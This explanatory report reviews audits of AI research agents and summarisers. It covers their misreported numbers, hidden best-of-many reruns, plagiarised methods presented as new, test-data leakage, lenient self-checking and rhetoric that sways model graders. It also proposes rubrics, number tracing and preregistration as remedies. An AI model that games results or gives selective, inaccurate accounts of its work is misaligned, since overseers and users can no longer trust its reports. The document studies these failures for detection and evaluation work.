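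Eight narratives were satisfactory on every point, seven had minor issues and two had serious errors. One of the two reported that a drug helped patients reach good vision sooner and concluded that it was superior, although the published study had found no such effect. The other claimed that patients who started with better sight kept good vision for a shorter time. The code had reversed the direction of that result, and the agent then interpreted it confidently.

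The mistakes did not consistently favour impressive findings. One narrative reported no significant drug effect on any outcome, and another reported no significant effect of age. In both cases, the original paper had reported one.

Five runs also used an unusual unit for the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. The published study gave a ratio of 1.43 for every five extra letters a patient could read on an eye chart at the start, while the five runs gave 1.075 per letter. The two figures agree, because 1.075⁵ is about 1.44. Both are correct, but the model's choice made the effect look smaller, since "7.5% higher" sounds much weaker than "43% higher". The likely cause is the default unit in the data.

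### How often summaries include the key numbers

Counts of how often model-written summaries include absolute risks, baselines or confidence intervals seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes from medicine and covers related omissions. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares what models keep in their summaries with what people consider important, on a scale from 1 to 5. For clinical trials, its examples include these:

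| Content of the summary | Kept by models | Models' stated importance | Importance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison between treatment and control groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The models kept recommendations more reliably than the comparison between groups, even though they rated the comparison as more important when asked. One of the three human raters objected that drawing implications is the reader's job. Readers would usually find the baseline in the comparison between groups, although a summary can compare two groups without giving either group's rate. These results cover only a few example questions.

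Older models also left out basic facts about trials. *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* checked 62 original abstracts, 62 by GPT-3.5 and 62 by GPT-4 against a standard reporting checklist. The main outcome appeared in 97% of the originals, 85% of GPT-3.5's abstracts and 56% of GPT-4's. A reader who doesn't know which outcome a trial was designed to test can't tell whether the reported one was picked because it looked good.

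In a blinded trial, by contrast, GPT-4o did better than human writers. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 summaries by GPT-4o with the published human summaries of the same reviews. Two assessors judged the results sufficiently summarised in 94% of ratings for GPT-4o and 61% for the human summaries, and the limitations sufficiently described in 64% and 36%. GPT-4o had a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, which the researchers had revised after earlier versions produced summaries with invented or missing content. The assessors' checklist had no separate item for absolute effects, so a summary might have passed with only relative figures.

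Models sometimes avoid numbers. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) describes a test in which four models were given patients' questions about words such as "rare" and "common". The models often declined to define the words numerically, especially when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* reports that, in a test of 800 prompts, models declined more than 90% of the time in some instances. Answering patients' questions is a different task from summarising a study, but omitting a number from a summary can also hide the size of an effect, whether good or bad.

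A direct count would need sources that state both the relative change and the rates behind it, so that any omission comes from the model and not the source. It would also need precise scoring rules. "Gives the event rate in each group" is easier to score consistently than "presents the benefit appropriately". When Rebitschek and colleagues had pairs of raters score chatbots' answers about cancer screening, agreement was 0.38 on one scale and 0.41 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

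## Audits of research agents' reports against their logs

An auditor can check a summary of a published study against the paper. When an agent has run the study itself, the auditor can instead check its report against the execution log to find out which run produced a reported number and what else the agent tried.

Suppose an agent reports that its new method reached an accuracy of 84.1%, averaged over ten runs. If the log contains only nine runs, the agent made an error. If 84.1% is the accuracy of the old method, the agent misattributed the number. If the agent ran the new method 30 times and averaged the best ten runs, it selected its results. If the number is right but the report leads with "better in nine runs out of ten" and omits the old method's average of 84.0%, the agent chose a flattering statistic. A complete log is enough to prove an error, a misattribution or a selection. For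 a flattering statistic, the log shows the omitted average, but the auditor still has to judge which figure the reader needed.

### Nine agents, 15 problems and 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, one of its authors proposed an unpublished follow-up and listed the conditions it had to meet. The agents saw all the conditions in advance, including rules of conduct such as requiring every number to trace to a log entry. They had no time limit and could revisit their work in up to five further rounds.

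GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times, with access to the code and logs. It applied an average of about 18 integrity checks per paper, such as whether the method in the paper matched the code. A paper failed if it failed any one of them. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed, and none of those met all the other conditions for completeness and scientific quality.

| Agent (15 papers each) | Papers that passed | Average share of checks passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions |
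|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 3 |

The rule that one failed check fails the whole paper greatly lowers the pass rate. The average paper passed about 72% of its checks, but only 16% of papers passed all of them. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 18 independent checks would pass them all only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). But the rule doesn't explain why six agents had no passing papers, because none of their 90 papers passed even 90% of the checks.

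The pass rate also depends on the grader. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and its own did best. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so that result doesn't depend on having an OpenAI model as the grader.

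With Opus 5.5 as the grader, the share of failed checks fell from 16.7% to 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and from 3.5% to 1.3% for OpenAI's. The drop was larger for Anthropic's agents in percentage points, which could be a sign of favouritism by the Anthropic grader, but it was larger for OpenAI's agents in relative terms. The differences between developers were not statistically significant, and the two graders also ran in different software.

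### Errors far outnumber signs of selection

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke down GPT-6 Astra's original verdicts by type of check. The last column of this table is an interpretation and not part of the grading.

| Subject of the check | Share of checks failed | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Match between paper and code | 52% | Error |
| Source of reported numbers | 38% | Error or misattribution |
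| Disclosure of what the agent held fixed | 32% | Omission |
| Adherence to the method stated in advance | 27% | Error, possibly selection |
| Claims about work done | 26% | Error or fabrication |
| Honest baselines | 8% | Error or flattering comparison |
| Selective reporting | 5% | Selection |
| Hard-coded results | 1% | Fabrication |

Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, was one of the rarest failures. More typically, an agent described its work almost correctly. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten runs with different random seeds (numbers that set the random parts of a run) when it had done nine. Both mistakes make the work sound more thorough than it was, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how often the errors had that effect. If most did, the papers would flatter the agents' work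 through mistakes rather than selection.

The 5% may also be too low. A grader can catch a wrong number of epochs with one comparison, but to catch an omission it has to check the report against every run the agent could have reported. The setting also left less room for selection than many real projects do, because the scientists had fixed much of the method and the conditions for success. In Gunsilius and colleagues' employment simulation, which left agents many more choices, selection was very common.

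Lee and colleagues found misleading comparisons or conclusions, their closest category to flattering statistics, in 21 papers (16%), all from the six agents that never passed. The category includes both badly chosen statistics and conclusions that go too far, so the share of papers with flattering statistics could be much lower. It could also be higher, because none of the checks covered whether a paper gave absolute differences where readers needed them.

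In another 23 papers, the agents developed their method using held-out data meant only for the final test. This can inflate a result in the same way as choosing between attempts by their test scores, which both systems did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Every agent had at least one paper with this fault, including one by GPT-6 Astra.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number that fails the tracing check may be a fabrication or a misattribution. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each in the agent's files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

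| Where the number came from | Results |
|---|---|
| The result described in the paper | 158 |
| Only a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Nowhere in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the agent's files. Because the sample contained extra numbers that were easy to trace, Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected this share to 81%. Their corrected figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results in the sampled papers were unsupported.

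Some cases are clear misattributions. One agent reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum simulation) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belonged to the baseline, which was not under the same constraints. Others reported a standard deviation as an average error, or the result of a single seed as the average over three seeds.

The four-in-five figure doesn't show that most unsupported numbers arose this way. The annotators chose the "wrong source" label whenever a value appeared in the files only for something else, and the files contain so many numbers that an invented value would often appear there too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by changing numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place and searching the files for the altered values. They found matches for 88% of them, or 72% when the search left out bulk data.

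One of the labelled numbers seems to be such a coincidence. The agent reported that its method multiplied the number of a certain quantum operation by 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. An invented number might match less often than an altered one, which stays close to a real result, but the labels can't separate misattribution from invention with any precision. The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication either, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

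The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, though both belonged to the research team and one had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. A count of how many of the 47 numbers made the agent's method look better would be more useful to readers. Mixing up two runs should make the method look better about as often as worse, unless the agent is quicker to detect the mix-ups that make it look worse.

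Human authors make many numerical mistakes too, and wrong numbers don't require an intention to mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That check only tested whether the numbers in a paper agreed with each other, so its rate isn't comparable to those from audits of agents' reports.

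### Agents check their own work too leniently

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to understand why so many papers failed. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

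In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. To confirm that every experiment had finished, it wrote a program that checked against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, which was accurate for the schedule, although four planned experiments had never run. Fable 5 relied on this count in later reviews. This was an error rather than a choice to flatter the results, but "41 of 41" in a report would reassure readers just as a flattering statistic does.

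GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about a failure. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to all the data. The method also needed more data than its target allowed, and lost to the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent reported these problems in its paper, though Lee and colleagues count the case as a failure to go back and improve the method.

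Lee and colleagues say the 64 submissions cover all nine agents, but also say they drew them from a set of 105, which is the output of only seven agents. The figure of 58 in 64 may therefore not apply to the newest models.

### False wins from noisy reruns

Lenient checking also affects how agents read individual experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results on two benchmarks. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent tries to train a small language model faster than the current record. In Chip-Bench, it tries to improve a hardware design. The table shows how often experiments given each verdict actually beat the best result so far in the same run.

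| Agent's verdict | Speedrun (310 experiments) | Chip-Bench (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

In the speedrun, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was much more likely to be one. On Chip-Bench, the agent's verdicts were almost uninformative, because experiments without a verdict did just as well.

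Shi and colleagues attribute the false wins in the speedrun to noise. Training the same model twice with the same settings gives slightly different results, and in the speedrun this difference was larger than the effect of most changes the agents tried. If a change does nothing, a single run with it has an even chance of beating a single run without it.

A simple model shows how quickly such false wins pile up. Suppose a share π of changes improve the result by δ and the rest do nothing. Each run has random error with standard deviation σ, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. If the agent calls every better-looking result an improvement, the share of its claimed improvements that are real is

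πΦ(δ/(σ√2)) / [πΦ(δ/(σ√2)) + (1 − π)/2].

If one change in ten is useful and its effect is as large as the noise (δ = σ), 14% of the agent's claimed wins are real. Even if the agent could recognise every useful change, the share would rise only to 18%, because half of the useless changes would still look like improvements. To do better, the agent has to require a larger difference. If it accepts only differences of more than two standard deviations, 32% of its claimed wins are real, but it misses about nine in ten useful changes. With eight runs of each version and the same rule, 71% of the wins are real and it finds half of the useful changes. This takes 16 runs per comparison instead of two.

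The agents seldom noticed that an improvement was false before building on it. In the speedrun, they followed up 91% of the experiments they had called improvements, and 60% of all follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on a false improvement.

These percentages describe notes in a log, and an agent may correct a false win before it writes its report. Shi and colleagues also counted only results that beat the best so far, but an agent that wrote "better" might have meant better than the previous version. A language model decided which notes counted as verdicts. The false wins are errors, because the agent mistook noise for progress. They become selective reporting if the agent then reports the lucky run and leaves out the others.

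Shi and colleagues looked for that kind of selection in 91 runs of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. They grouped 36 rule breaches committed by six models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of them, nearly all for writing training data based on test questions. The two GPT models accounted for four, but in three of those the agent reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of methods, including misattributing a score on part of the test to the whole test.

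### The best of many near-identical runs

The clearest case of selection comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to invent a new technique for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

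When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of the study, the agents then submitted the best result on each dataset. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its report, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report at all. Owen and Bye write that both agents recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, but leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

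An agent that picks the best result separately for each dataset reports an average that no single version of its model achieved, and this inflates the average more than picking the best complete run. Suppose a useless method is run ten times on four datasets, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on each score. The average over the four datasets has a standard deviation of σ/2, so picking the best of the ten complete runs overstates the method by about 0.77σ on average. Picking the best of ten on each dataset overstates each score, and therefore the average, by about 1.54σ on average.

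Without the reruns, Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's gave a small one, apparently because the model had copied methods it already had access to. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times the part that didn't come from reruns achieved only 15%. A developer who pays for computing by the hour would need the 15% figure rather than the more flattering 35%.

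Both reports also made the techniques sound newer than they were, by describing mechanisms that did little and barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports "weren't directly untrue", so this is spin by omission. Exposing it required the log, where the agents' reasoning showed where the ideas had come from. InnovationEval has only one task so far, and that task gave the agents a score to beat, the kind of goal most likely to reward lucky reruns.

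### Agents that reported negative results

Agents behaved quite differently when they were given a research question instead of a score to beat. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations," in which researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, along with up to six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and had authors of that paper review the result. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one question about the personas of language models and another about detecting when data have changed.

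Both papers were clear rejections, but the researchers who checked the code and the raw model calls found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agent dropped its more marketable claims and ran tests that could weaken its own claims. In the persona project, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the other project, a replication seemed to reverse a negative finding, which would have made the paper more exciting, but the agent examined the statistics and found a mistake.

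The logs showed that subagents, to which the main agent had delegated work, reported five false or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft. It had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, so an agent without those instructions might have missed some.

The papers still had problems of emphasis. One outside review tool available to the agent was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. In a small case of selective emphasis, the final report in both projects cited that recommendation as important context, even though the agent's own reviewer had never accepted a draft. The agent also overgeneralised a negative result, concluding from a few failed signals that no signal of that kind could work. This made the paper sound more definitive but not more successful. One human reviewer also suspected that the agent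 had made choices after seeing the results.

This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' audit, in which all 15 papers by the same model failed on integrity. The discrepancy is partly due to their stricter standard. An agent that ran nine seeds but reports ten fails their test, but a reviewer looking for attempts to make a result more compelling might let it pass. Two projects are also too few to show that such attempts are rare. Comparing tasks is more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which concealed its lucky reruns in InnovationEval but registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result when the shadow evaluation's researchers gave it the question about changed data.

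### Whether newer models do better

In Lee and colleagues' audit, newer models did much better than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra had 11 papers pass and GPT-5.6 Sol had six, while Claude Opus 5.5 had four and Opus 5 had none. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the count of papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence fell from 14 to five, and the count with misleading comparisons or conclusions fell from three to none.

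Opus 5.5's improvement may be mostly in the numbers that the grader, GPT-6 Astra, looked at. The grader made only two or three checks per paper on where numbers came from, and tended to examine headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran an automatic claim-to-evidence checker over all the numbers in the papers. It could confirm the source of only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, against 12% for Opus 5, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The checker fails to trace many numbers that a person can, and it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so these figures are better for comparing agents than for judging any one of them.

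A report with more accurate numbers can still give an unfair account of where a result came from. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score in InnovationEval, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of SDPO, but its report didn't mention SDPO or say that the method built on existing work. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several poor results, and presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

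## Grading reports for misleading figures

A grader needs written rules to tell a flattering figure from a fair one, and medicine already has some in CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Under the 2025 version, as under the 2010 one, authors should give both the absolute and the relative effect for any outcome that either happens or doesn't. For every outcome, they must also give each group's result and an effect size with its precision, such as a confidence interval. A report with only a win rate would fail because it leaves out the group results.

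Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, forbids Claude from trying to create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. Under either rule, a model that knows the new support tool saves an average of 1.2 seconds shouldn't tell a manager only that it is faster on 70% of tickets.

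Both developers' rules depend on what the model was trying to do, which a grader can't see. CONSORT's rules are easier to apply because a grader can check whether a number is reported. A rubric for misleading figures can work the same way, by having graders check for information whose omission usually misleads readers.

### A rubric applied to two reports

Suppose two analysts report the ticket test from the beginning, and retraining staff would cost the equivalent of 2 seconds per ticket.

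Report A has the headline "New tool faster on 70% of tickets". Its text reads: "The new tool beat the old one on 70% of tickets, with a median saving of 6 seconds (p < 0.001). Some tickets took slightly longer."

Report B is headlined "New tool saves 1.2 seconds per ticket, too little to pay for retraining". Its text reads: "In one test on 1,000 tickets, mean handling time fell from 300 to 298.8 seconds, a saving of 1.2 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.7). Retraining costs the equivalent of 2 seconds per ticket. The tool was 6 seconds faster on 700 tickets and 10 seconds slower on 300. The plan, dated before the test, named mean handling time as the main measure. The table below covers the only other outcomes, customer satisfaction and reopened tickets."

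Every number in both reports is correct.

| Item | What the grader looks for | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The starting value | Fail: no mention of 300 seconds | Pass |
| Absolute difference | The mean change over all cases, in original units | Fail: the 6 seconds is a median | Pass: 1.2 seconds |
| Sample size and interval | The number of cases and a range for the effect | Fail: only a p-value | Pass |
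| Metrics and runs tried | A count of all outcomes and runs | Fail: no count | Pass, if the logs agree |
| Metric fixed in advance | A dated plan that names the main measure | Fail: no plan | Pass, if the date is genuine |
| Size against a threshold | A comparison with the smallest worthwhile effect | Fail: no threshold | Pass: 1.2 against 2 |
| One scale for benefits and harms | Gains and losses in the same units | Fail: gains in seconds, losses as "slightly longer" | Pass |
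| Headline | The decision-relevant figure | Fail: 70% | Pass |

The exact wording of an item matters. If the second item asked only for "an absolute figure", Report A would pass by giving 6 seconds, which is a real saving in the original units but five times the mean saving.

The interval and the threshold are most useful together. The savings have a standard deviation of 7.3 seconds, so the standard error of the mean is 7.3/√1,000, or 0.23 seconds, and the interval is 1.2 ± 0.45 seconds. The whole interval lies above zero and below the 2-second threshold, so the tool almost certainly saves time but not enough to meet the threshold. Report A's p-value is evidence only that the tool saves time.

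A total score can hide a serious fault. If the writer of Report A kept the headline and put all of Report B's text in an appendix, the report would pass seven of the eight items, but a manager who read only the first line would be no better informed. A report that fails the headline item should therefore fail overall, whatever its total.

The person who asked for the analysis should set the threshold. Otherwise, a model that knows the rubric could satisfy the item by declaring any saving above 1 second worthwhile. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a model revising AI-written papers. Telling the model about six measures of weak reasoning, such as the share of citations that a paper never relates to other work, improved its scores without repairing the reasoning. Revision worked better when a second step checked each change against the original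 paper and the experiment records. This closed 63% of the gap to human-written papers that remained after the best ordinary revision method.

### Auditing with and without the logs

A grader can judge six of the eight items from the report and the request. These aren't enough to judge the other two, the count of metrics and runs and the date of the plan, because a writer can state them falsely. Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the work behind a report. They gave a language model rules describing what to look for, along with research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half of which had a known fault. The faults were choosing easy datasets, leaking test data, misusing metrics, selecting results after the fact, and making undisclosed changes to the data.

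The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the finished paper, compared with 50% for guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. These figures, from the version published in October 2026, replace the 51.4% and 74.0% in an earlier version, which did not cover undisclosed changes to the data.

Luo and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.42 for the auditor with only the paper and 0.81 with the logs and code. F1 combines the share of faulty projects an auditor catches with the share of flagged projects that are actually faulty. If the F1 and accuracy figures describe the same pooled set of projects, the auditor with only the paper caught about a third of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it caught nearly four in five faulty projects and wrongly flagged about one in six sound ones.

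The earlier version has a breakdown by type of fault, and two of the types bear directly on flattering figures:

| Fault | Evidence | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric misuse | Paper only | 42% | 44% |
| Metric misuse | Paper, logs and code | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results after the fact | Paper only | 32% | 25% |
| Selecting results after the fact | Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% |

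With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects for metric misuse slightly more often than faulty ones. Access to the logs and code fixed that, but the auditor still wrongly flagged 29% of sound projects, which is a serious problem when misuse is rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports misused a metric, an auditor with these error rates would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 276 of the other 950, so only 12% of the reports it flagged would be faulty. A company could use such an auditor to decide which reports a person should read, but not to reject reports automatically.

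The test may also overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. Neither system had misused metrics in Luo and colleagues' experiments, so the researchers created all the faulty examples by altering sound projects. The altered logs may contain cruder faults than an agent would produce. The auditor also had rules written for each fault. Luo and colleagues warn that it isn't a general-purpose auditor and may miss subtler or unfamiliar forms of misuse.

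The poor result with the paper alone is less worrying for the other six items. An auditor who sees only Report A can tell that it has no baseline, but not whether the analyst also measured reopened tickets. Checking for a missing baseline should be easier than detecting a hidden choice, although Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

Even complete logs do not show analyses the agent never ran. An auditor has to run other analyses, or ask other agents to run them, to learn that a result lies at one end of the plausible range, as in the persona-driven reports that most reviewers passed.

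### Tracing a number to its source

An auditor who has the logs still has to match each number in the report to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does this for papers written by research agents, in four steps and without using a language model.

1. It extracts numbers from the paper along with their context. For a number in a sentence this is the surrounding 160 characters, and for a number in a table it is the row label, column header and caption.
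2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores code, notes and drafts, because a number that an agent typed into its notes isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how well each match fits the context. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words attached to the value in the file, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). With nine words in C, six in E and three in common, the score is 3/(√12 × √9), or about 0.29.
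4. It repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a result file under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a match score of 0.38, and certified the number. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify it. A human annotator agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

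People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be traceable to the right result (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). They also judged 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers traceable (63%). A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number is traceable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Many of the traceable numbers that weren't certified came from sentences containing several numbers, which weakened the match, or from files with vague labels.

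Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the program with two alternatives. Checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files was almost useless, since it accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers when given the same evidence as the annotators, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with seven for the program. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

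None of these checks would catch Report A, because its 70% figure traces to the right result. Tracing a figure also doesn't show whether the experiment was sound.

### How rhetoric moves model graders

Model graders also respond to wording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with instructions to preserve the methods, values and findings. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation in one of two directions. When the aspect was evidence, one version emphasized the reported comparisons and patterns more, and the other emphasized the method's advantages less.

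Five models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites. In the standard condition, they used an ordinary conference rubric. In the strict condition, they also had to require concrete evidence for high ratings and could not reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The table shows how many points higher the bolder or more elaborate version scored than its opposite, on a scale where 6 means acceptable.

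| What the rewrite changed | Gap, standard review | Gap, strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Breadth of the claims | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Formality of technical language | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Across both conditions, the version that emphasized the evidence more was 13 percentage points more likely to reach a score of 6. This kind of rewriting most resembles a flattering statistic, because it changes which results stand out and is meant to keep the values the same.

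The strict instructions lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Li and colleagues conclude that strictness had no consistent effect on this sensitivity, but they average all the rewrites, so gains from one direction largely cancel losses from the other. The reviewers' sensitivity to emphasis on the evidence, measured by the gap between the two directions, rose by about half under strict review.

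Some of the effect may be legitimate. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, labels and code. A version that plays down a method's advantages may therefore leave out something a reviewer should know. Li and colleagues also did not test human reviewers, who can also be swayed by emphasis.

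The effect also varied by reviewer. GPT-5.5's scores changed relatively little, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the rewrites about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average. A writer therefore can't count on one style to raise every reviewer's scores, but a writer who knows which model will grade the report might find a style that raises that model's scores.

Persuasive writing can sway an overall score more easily than it can sway the answers to a list of specific questions. "Does the report state the mean difference?" has the same answer however confident the prose is. This favours an itemised rubric, but Li and colleagues tested only broad ratings, so their study gives no direct evidence that itemising solves the problem. The answers to the items also have to determine the verdict. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist,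 in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. Model reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers, and some raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance.

Itemised grading doesn't remove differences between graders. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many research papers as GPT-6 Astra. Each grader agreed with itself on at least 93% of items when it repeated a review, but the two agreed with each other on only 81% of the integrity items. Corrected for chance, their agreement on those items was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Running one grader several times can therefore make its verdicts look more certain than they are. Nobody settled the disagreements, so it is unknown whether the stricter grader was more accurate. A pass rate means little unless the grader is named, and a fair comparison of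 two models' reports needs the same grader for both.

### Preregistration for agents

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. A grader can then check whether the reported metric is the one the researchers planned. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI agents should preregister them too. Running another version of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many more versions than they could with human subjects, where time and money limit them.

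Vaccaro shows the danger with a simulation of anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the effect and present them as a check on each other.

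Her proposal is for people who study agents, but the problem is the same when the agent is the analyst, and much of her template would still apply. Researchers use it to state the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rules for interpreting the result and excluding data. They also separate planned tests from exploration and report how many versions they tried while developing the experiment. For the ticket test, a plan could be as short as "Compare mean handling time over all tickets, exclude none, and switch if the saving exceeds 2 seconds."

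Software could enforce such a plan more strictly than a journal can. The system that runs the agent could withhold the data until the agent has submitted its plan, then store the plan where the agent can't edit it. Without those controls, an agent could try 50 analyses in a few minutes and write the plan afterwards.

There is some indirect evidence that a plan would help. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code rarely relaxed a rule it had set in advance, and most of the biased verdicts came from runs with no such rule. But in the audit of 135 research papers, agents failed 27% of the checks on whether they had followed their stated method, so someone still has to compare the report with the plan. Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies by human researchers report smaller effects and more null results. That may be because preregistration reduces selection, but researchers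 who preregister may also differ from those who don't.

Liu and colleagues would go further and have a journal or conference judge the question and the planned evidence before anyone knows the results. The journal or conference would promise to publish if the authors carried out the plan faithfully. Agents would check that the plan, the files and the final claims were consistent, and people would decide whether any departure from the plan was justified. Some journals already offer the basic arrangement, called Registered Reports, but the version with agents is an untested proposal.

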